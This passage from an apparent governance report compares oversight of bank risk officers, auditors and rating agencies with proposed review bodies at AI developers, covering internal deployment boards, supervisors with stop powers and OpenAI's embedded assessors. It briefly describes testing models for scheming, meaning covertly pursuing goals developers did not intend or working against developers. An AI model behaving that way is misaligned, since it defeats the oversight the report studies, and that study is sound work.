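The results conflict less if we distinguish between having a chief risk officer and how much power that officer has. Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded whether an executive had "risk" in their title. They could not tell from public documents whether the executive had the right expertise or actually reported to the risk committee. Ellul and Yerramilli used a much broader definition, which could include a chief credit officer with bank-wide duties. By 2008 every bank in their sample met it, so the differences they found between banks at the height of the crisis came from the officer's rank and pay and from the quality of the committee.

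A law can make a bank appoint a risk officer much more easily than it can make the chief executive listen to one. Banks that appointed a risk officer only when the law forced them to had presumably not felt much need for one, and may have given the new officer little influence. Ellul and Yerramilli noted that banks might appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" while traders and executives kept the real power. Such officers would have had, at most, what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority.

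A powerful risk officer's effect also depends on the officer's aims. The officer should make a bank safer if they want to avoid disasters, but may make it riskier if they want higher returns. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul 2015), a later review of the research, concludes that risk management can reduce the risk of very large losses if it is combined with a suitable business model and culture. That condition is sensible, but it makes the research less useful to regulators, who can specify a reporting line far more easily than a culture.

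There is fairly good evidence that appointing a chief risk officer does little by itself. The evidence that high rank and direct access to the board help is weaker, but still worth acting on. None of these studies randomly assigned strong and weak risk officers to banks, as researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did with payment arrangements for auditors.

### Paul Moore and HBOS

Averages also don't show what happens to an individual who objects. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. In February 2009, Moore told the House of Commons Treasury Committee he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He believed he had lost his job for saying so. He said the executive who took over responsibility for risk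 came from sales and had never been a risk manager.

HBOS denied that it had punished Moore. It said he had lost his post in a reorganisation and that it had preferred someone else for the new job. The bank had also asked the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate his claims, and KPMG rejected them. Crosby said the allegations had no merit, but he resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, the day after they became public.

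KPMG was also the bank's auditor and earned regular fees from it, so its conclusion was unlikely to satisfy Moore, even if it investigated carefully. He settled his legal claim in 2005 and accepted a confidentiality agreement. The public heard his side only after HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and a competitor, Lloyds, took it over.

The near-collapse does not prove that Moore was right about why he was dismissed. His warnings did not quite predict it either, since they were largely about selling to ordinary customers, while the bank's heaviest losses came from lending to companies. But even if HBOS's account of the dismissal is accurate, Moore had little protection, because the chief executive could reorganise the risk department, abolish the post of someone who had criticised the bank, and choose the successor. Other risk managers at HBOS could not know whether Moore's warnings had contributed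 to his dismissal, and the safest assumption for their careers was that they had.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Laura Izurieta gave up the role in April, and her successor, Kim Olson, took over around the end of the year. During the gap, interest rates rose quickly and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost much of their value. The bank failed on 10 March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money.

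The vacancy is unlikely to have caused the failure. The bank had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a risk officer. A new officer in the summer of 2022 could have pressed the bank to sell bonds or protect itself against higher rates, but by then either step would have been expensive.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, found in its review of the collapse that the bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on how much it could lose from a change in interest rates. In April 2022 the bank changed its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits with it. This lowered the calculated risk, although the bank had not sold any bonds to reduce it. Such a change is easier to make when the post of chief risk officer is vacant, because nobody is clearly responsible for opposing it.

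### Reporting to two bosses

American law already required Silicon Valley Bank to have a chief risk officer. *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, now applies to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has matching requirements for those with between $50 billion and $100 billion. The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

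This double reporting line is a compromise. An officer who reported only to the chief executive would depend on that person to pass bad news to the directors, while one who reported only to part-time directors might miss the meetings at which executives plan new business. Reporting to both lets the officer take part in those meetings and still go to the directors if the chief executive ignores a warning.

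The chief risk officer must report regularly to the board's risk committee and tell it about new risks and weaknesses in the bank's controls. The committee cannot have other duties, and it must meet at least once every three months and keep full records, including of its decisions on risk. Its chair cannot have worked for the bank in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive of the bank. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

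That is more than any law requires of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Quarterly meetings are still slow for urgent disputes, so much depends on informal contact. In Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, one risk officer said he spoke to his committee's chair about every other week. The article also notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk officer and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012.

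The US rule is much weaker on what happens after a disagreement. It requires the bank to pay the officer in a way that is "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of its risks, which should rule out a bonus based on trading profits. But it doesn't specify who sets the pay, and it doesn't restrict who may dismiss the officer or why. A chief executive who dislikes the officer's report to the committee can still try to replace the officer. The rule also sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

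The rule does not give the chief risk officer a veto either. The officer oversees the bank's risk limits, but under a neighbouring rule on liquidity (the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time), senior management approves new products and lines of business. Many banks' own policies do give risk officers a veto, but the chief executive or the board can presumably change those policies.

The comparison of banks on either side of the $50 billion threshold is a little discouraging. Banks above it had to appoint a chief risk officer with a double reporting line, and they became no safer than those below. Aebi and colleagues found a result that favours direct reporting to the board, but the banks with that arrangement had chosen it. A reporting line probably helps most where directors want to hear from the risk officer, and those may be the same directors who would have asked for one anyway.

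### Rules against dismissal

European Union law, unlike the American rule, bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without the prior approval of its management body "in its supervisory function" (Article 76(5) of Directive 2013/36/EU). In a country such as Germany, this means the supervisory board, which is separate from the executives who run the bank. In a bank with a single board, it means the directors when they are overseeing management, a job that falls mainly to non-executive directors. The head of risk must also have direct access to the management body in its supervisory function when necessary.

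The chief executive therefore has to explain a dismissal to directors who do not work for them and who may already have heard the officer's side. If such a rule had covered Moore's post, Crosby would have needed the directors' approval to remove him. They might well have given it, because the rule does not limit the grounds for dismissal and a reorganisation sounds like a good reason, but they would at least have had to decide whether they believed that explanation. The rule also does not stop executives from making the officer's job unpleasant in smaller ways, as some of Boeing's certification engineers said their managers had done.

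EU law on data protection limits the reasons for dismissal instead. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal information lawfully, and Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing that job. An employer can get around this rule by giving another reason, so German law allows dismissal only for a serious cause, even if the reason is unrelated to data protection. The engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer in a reorganisation because it wanted to move the work to an outside provider. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that a country may have such a strict law, provided that it does not undermine the GDPR's aims, for example by keeping in place an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly. The court applied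 the same test in 2023 in a case about the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden, which had removed an officer who also chaired its works council, a body that represents employees. The court added that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role lets them decide why and how the organisation uses personal data. Under a similar test, Jared Kaplan could not both oversee the development of Anthropic's models and judge whether they are safe to release.

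## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: the Gujarat audit experiment

Most banks chose their own arrangements for risk officers. In a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers instead randomly chose which plants could keep hiring and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results for 473 plants in 2009 and 2010.

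### How a plant bought its audit

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant in the study hired a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator could fine or close a plant that exceeded the pollution limits.

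The scheme had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. Yet auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Some reports cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. The average was 24,000 rupees among plants that disclosed a price, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

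### The four changes

The researchers and the regulator left 240 plants under the old rules and changed the rules for the other 233. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.

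The fourth change came in the second year, when the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the most accurate half got 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited under the old rules. The auditors there did not expect these checks, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

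### How a false pass arises

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In a hypothetical case, a plant emits 210 and its auditor reports 140. The auditor saves the cost of a laboratory test and keeps a customer, and the regulator sees a passing result. Reporting 140 is also safer than reporting 60, because an unusually low reading might attract attention.

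Ten days later, engineers from a college measure 205. A single gap of 65 proves little, since emissions vary from day to day. But an honest auditor's readings should be above the college's about as often as below them. They would be below the college's at eight or more of nine plants only about 2% of the time by chance.

Some of the gaps have an innocent explanation. Plants knew the audit date in advance and could run their filters properly that day, whereas the colleges visited unannounced. But this was true under both sets of rules, so it can't easily explain why the gaps shrank under the new ones.

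Repeating one reading in five as a check is enough to make faking readings risky. An auditor who makes up ten readings has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be repeated.

### What the auditors and plants did

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit, where the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

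The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. A firm might have sent its more careful staff to the plants where the colleges were checking, but the result still makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. It is also a reason for a company not to rely on appointing reviewers of good character.

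About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants themselves and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Its size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules affect the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

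The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Plants responded to better information mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it.

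The new rules also did little about plants that avoided review. In each group, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year. Some had closed or were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues saw signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. Axon similarly bypassed its ethics board when it announced a drone plan without submitting it for review.

### Which change made the difference

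The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work, all at the same 233 plants. They had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment can't establish that paying reviewers from an independent fund would work without the other changes.

There is some evidence that accuracy pay worked. When it began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the others. But the researchers did not randomise this change. They also used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked, so auditors may have become more honest because they realised that someone was comparing the numbers. The mix of audit firms also changed at the start of the year.

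The repeat measurements probably made audit reports more accurate even without the other changes. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked their work at another plant. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain the result. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but travelling to the plant and taking proper samples cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than making up the figures. If nobody checked, the average auditor could therefore have earned more by inventing the readings than by taking them, even at the higher fee. With checks, a decent fee gives auditors a reason to report honestly, because they risk losing it if they are caught.

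The case for random assignment rests on reasoning alone, though the reasoning is good. If plants can still choose their auditor, a firm with a reputation for leniency gets more work even when a central pool pays. Meta's trust changed who pays the Oversight Board's members, but nobody rechecks a random sample of their decisions, so the Gujarat result gives that arrangement only limited support.

The regulator adopted much of the package. It approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also describes the 2015 reform. Duflo and colleagues had tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but warned that the effect might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude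 with the auditors.

### Bias without a bribe

Unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading, a reviewer who has to make a judgement may favour their employer without knowing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems to which the rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that a possible investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

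That gap is modest, but it appeared even though the client was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accountancy firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form with "bias" in its title.

Moore and his colleagues then ran two laboratory studies, each with 112 members of the public. They put people in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

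In the first of these studies, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Many advisers evidently believed their own side's case and lost money as a result.

The bias was similar whether advisers received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or the hope of future business. In the second study everyone received a fixed fee, and the two sides still differed by about $5 million. Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to remove the conflict. This goes further than their evidence. The first study had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. A $3 bonus is also a much weaker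 incentive than the threat of losing a professional licence.

Still, removal protection and a fixed salary may not prevent the unconscious bias that the studies identify. A reviewer at an AI company who has both could come to share the views of the engineers they work near, and would sincerely deny it. That bias is harder to correct than the problem the Gujarat reforms addressed, because the auditors there could choose to stop making up numbers.

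### When Standard & Poor's changed who paid

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had done so four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so that any change in a bond's quality would affect both ratings.

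While investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After issuers began paying instead, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In an earlier summary of the research, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, the equivalent of moving one bond in five up a full category. The rise occurred only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was high or the bond was of lower quality.

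However, a higher rating may also be a more accurate one. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that companies share more private information with an agency they hire. He found that the more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. On this view, S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it knew less about the companies it rated.

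Both explanations could be partly right. Weaker companies may have had more to gain from a flattering rating and more useful information to reveal. It is less clear why private information should matter more when the fee is higher, so that part of the pattern favours Jiang and colleagues' conflict-of-interest explanation.

Charging investors does not make an agency neutral either, since investors want particular answers. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study that found signs that agencies lean towards the positions of the investors who pay them, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. A central pool like Gujarat's avoids this bias only if the people who run it have no stake in the result.

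### Auditors and internal reviewers

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign among hundreds of plants, but an AI company usually has one review body, and few outsiders know enough to replace it at short notice. Random assignment would require several companies to share a group of qualified reviewers, perhaps paid from a pooled fund, as some proposals for AI evaluators suggest. Reviewers who changed company every year would also have to keep learning new systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for this reason.

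Repeat measurement is easier to copy, since a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on a new model and compare the results. But the reviewers must also decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable, which can't be measured.

Paying reviewers for accuracy would be harder still. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges that a launch carries a 2% chance of a serious accident and refuses to approve it. If the company launches anyway, there is a 98% chance that no serious accident will happen and the reviewer will look too cautious. A bonus based on the outcome would then reward colleagues who had approved the launch.

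The Gujarat auditors were also outsiders with no veto. They sent readings to a regulator, which decided whether to punish the plant. A truthful report might cost the plant money later, but it did not stop production that day. An internal reviewer with a veto can stop a launch at once, so executives have a stronger reason to pressure that reviewer than the plants had to pressure their auditors.

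## Proposals and rules for review bodies at AI developers

Most proposals for stronger review at AI companies would move reviewers, or the source of their pay, outside the company to protect them from commercial pressure. The proposals differ on which decisions reviewers should control and what should happen when a company ignores the reviewers.

### An outside board bound by contract

The most familiar design is an ethics board in a separate legal entity, much like Meta's Oversight Board but with authority over AI models. The company's directors, or a temporary committee, choose the first members, and the board then chooses their successors. The terms on dismissal and pay also resemble Meta's. Removing a member early requires both misconduct and a special majority, and the company pays in advance through a trust.

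These terms protect the members well, but they don't make the company follow the board's decisions. If the company has only promised in a contract to do so, a court will usually award compensation for a breach and leave the product on the market. The board's own loss is also hard to identify. A company could instead write the board's rights into its charter, or give the board a special class of share, as Anthropic did for its Trust. Courts can enforce such rights more directly, but few companies are likely to give up that much control.

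A company can also weaken a binding veto through the voting rule. If a nine-member board needs six votes to refuse a launch, four members can let it through, whereas requiring six votes to approve would allow four members to stop it.

### A board for models used inside the company

A veto over releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether employees may start using a new model. Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers.

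Under this plan, a team of employees would test each advanced model before its first internal use. The team would look for dangerous abilities and for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. It would report to the board, which could consult other experts before making the final decision. If the board approved the model, it would also write the rules on who could use it and for what. For example, it might give a security research team full access and the sales team none. The board could then inspect usage records and audit people's permissions, and software could lock out anyone who broke the rules.

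The company would appoint independent experts to this board, or a government agency would supply the members for models that affect national security. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. They are much less specific about who could dismiss the members or pay them. In a footnote, they concede that an outside board can fail if others have the authority to disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's board of 2023.

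A company that appoints its own overseers can presumably abolish them too. Government officials in that role would be better protected from the company's executives, but their own superiors might want a powerful model for defence or intelligence work and put the same pressure on them.

### A supervisor the company cannot dismiss

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes bank supervision as its model. It argues that supervision works because the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay, everyone knows how a concern escalates from a question to an order, and the supervisor can act at the end of that process. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt their ideas.

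One proposal would place an independent team inside each AI laboratory, with the same access as employees. The team's head could stop training runs above a stated amount of computing, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The head would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Participating companies would pay into a pooled fund, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. Central payment was only one part of the package of audit reforms that worked in Gujarat, but this proposal also includes several of the other protections.

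A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's directors and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the company would have a right to a fast appeal. Each company would publish who holds these powers and who can override them. Overrides would still be possible, but each one would be made public, with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

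The independent body would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No company under review could have a seat. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the fund would need at least five contributors, who could include investors. The draft terms do not specify who would choose the first members.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a body too small for its part in their plan. It would mainly judge companies' public answers about who controls their AI systems, without inspecting models. To decide within days whether to extend a stop on a training run, it would need engineers and access to secret test results. The stop is meant for a later stage, however. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who can refuse what, which any company could do alone.

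### One disputed release under each design

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model that is good at finding security flaws in software, and its engineers have used it for two months. The reviewers think criminals could get around its safeguards, but the executives want to release it on Friday because a competitor plans a launch the following week. The company's rules require a strict review of any model that scores above 80 on a test of hacking ability, and this one scores 78.

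An outside board's power depends largely on its contract. If the contract covers only models above a threshold of 80, the board never reviews the case. If it covers every release, the board can refuse on Thursday if enough members agree, but the executives can still launch on Friday and risk having to pay compensation later. Rights attached to a special share would let the board seek a court order, though a court might not act before the weekend.

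The board overseeing internal use would have considered this model two months earlier. If it had refused to let the engineers use the model, there might be no launch. But the board could reasonably have allowed a small group of trained staff to use it under close monitoring. The board has no authority over the public release, and the launch would then go ahead, even though safe use by 50 engineers is little evidence of how dangerous the model would be with millions of customers.

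The supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues could not stop a model that scores 78 if the published list of actions starts at 80. If the model scored 83, the supervisor could stop the launch on Thursday night. The launch might still go ahead later if the company won its appeal, the independent body declined to extend the stop, or someone used an override and accepted the publicity. The company could also withdraw from the contract, a weakness that Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge.

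A fixed threshold, like the 78 in the example, protects a company from arbitrary refusals, but it lets through a model that is dangerous for a reason the test doesn't measure. OpenAI's safety committee has an approval right that also covers models below the company's own thresholds. Either of the other plans could adopt the same rule, though its reviewer's decisions would then be less predictable.

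### How companies' published rules score

Most AI companies promise less than any of these designs would require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with quotations and reasons, and weighted the results to produce an overall score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

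The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest score, 7%.

The companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for these, but far fewer described anyone who could challenge the decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic scored high, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having a group that can challenge management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Nine scored 10% or less for oversight of risk by a board committee, while OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%.

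A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the 12 would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting companies to adopt these practices, since banks and airlines developed many of them long ago. That is plausible, but the companies with the least to lose from a strict rule may also be the most willing to publish one.

As Stelling and colleagues point out, the scores measure what companies have written down, and a company's practices can be better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI earned its 90% because its rules let a committee of directors reverse a launch decision, and it would have earned the same score even if that committee had no staff. The governance criteria fall under six headings, from decision-making to transparency, and none covers how a company pays its reviewers or when it may dismiss them. A company could therefore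 improve its score considerably without giving its reviewers any more protection from executives' pressure.

### What outside rules add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some reviewers legal protection that their employers cannot withdraw. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly.

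The Act protects reports to a superior, so a written refusal that explains a catastrophic risk might qualify. That would help a reviewer more than a right to contact the regulator after losing the argument, which is roughly what Boeing's certification engineers have. But the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A reviewer who objects to a lesser danger has weaker protection, and members of an outside board are probably not employees.

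SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even if the fine were certain, $1 million would make little difference to executives who expect to gain $200 million from a launch, as in the worked example of an override, though the accompanying investigation could cost them much more.

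Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough resources. They also agree not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about such risks. The code does not give any reviewer a veto. Signing is voluntary, but the code is harder to ignore than an ordinary promise because signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI developers have applied since August 2025, and the power to fine them was scheduled to begin a year later.

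Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 813 sets up a system for approving outside evaluators but does not require companies to hire one. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months.

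An auditor could discover that executives had overridden a refusal or withheld a model from the reviewers. But a company that releases a model every two months could release six between annual audits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined, so even a recent audit may provide little evidence about the model in dispute.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is legally the weakest of the four. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, as the Associated Press reported. The accord is already in effect, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A reviewer may still be able to use it to remind directors of the commitments their chief executive signed in front of the president.

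### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has since linked the accord to a new programme in which staff from four organisations will examine its safety work as "embedded assessors". It announced its agreements with the organisations on 16 November 2026, and thezvi describes the terms in detail.

Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.

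The fourth is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. This looks much like contract work to thezvi. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

Depending on the project, the assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. This lets them learn far more than an outsider could from a public model, and gives them more information than OpenAI's directors seem to have had in 2023. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

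Publication is more restricted. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

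Apollo's terms compare fairly well with those of an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which the participating companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo's terms are also better than anything in the companies' published rules. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 a score of zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. But OpenAI could call an embarrassing fact confidential, and it isn't clear who would settle the dispute.

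It is also unclear who pays for the assessments. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations usually happen because a company has agreed to them or has commissioned and paid for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism even if the company isn't paying.

None of the known terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. If Apollo's team became alarmed in its second month, it could try to persuade OpenAI's managers and put its concerns in a report. It would have less power than OpenAI's own safety committee, although it might well know more. The committee would gain a useful source of evidence if the assessors could send it their findings directly, before OpenAI's managers asked to remove anything.

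### The pledges of September

In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The November programme falls short of that promise because the projects are temporary and limited to particular subjects. thezvi's most serious complaint is that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the questions in California's lawsuit.

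Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee hesitate to bring a complaint about a manager.

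Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recalled hearing outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three may resent their former employer. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information improperly during work with an outside safety group. Whether or not OpenAI was right, its remaining employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

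OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is reasonable for a first attempt. A company that has just had several security failures has good reason to limit who can read its source code and messages. Those failures are a weaker reason for the approved list, since OpenAI could protect its secrets with a confidentiality agreement and still let any employee speak to an assessor alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the METR project is extremely narrow but that the collaborations are worthwhile if broader ones follow. Transluce expects to return in early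 2027 for about eight weeks with wider access, which will be an early sign of whether the collaborations are becoming broader.

Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. Kalkar and colleagues report that it has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to build an evaluation business, and that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen in the two companies' programmes. Accenture has plenty of staff, but it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in good relations with developers. In early November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which worried some people in the field. That is a good sign for publication, but it doesn't establish that outsiders now have the same access as an employee.

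Anthropic has not matched the bank supervisors it cites as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that its plan lacks separate funding, a way to escalate concerns and the power to act. They wrote in October that no laboratory had yet described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

### The case against a strong veto

Companies have legitimate reasons to avoid giving outsiders veto power. Reviewers who cannot be fired may be wrong, and the people who would have benefited from a blocked model won't know what they missed. Reviewers may also get more blame for approving a disastrous model than for delaying a useful one, and so refuse too often.

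The cost could be large even with a good reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 launches in 100 are dangerous. The reviewer refuses 90% of the dangerous launches and mistakenly refuses 10% of the other 98. That makes 1.8 correct refusals and 9.8 mistaken ones, so about five refusals in six are wrong. If each mistake costs the company $50 million, the mistakes cost $490 million in total. The veto is worth having only if a dangerous launch would do more than

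$490 million / 1.8 ≈ $272 million

of harm on average. A catastrophe would do far more, but many bad launches would not.

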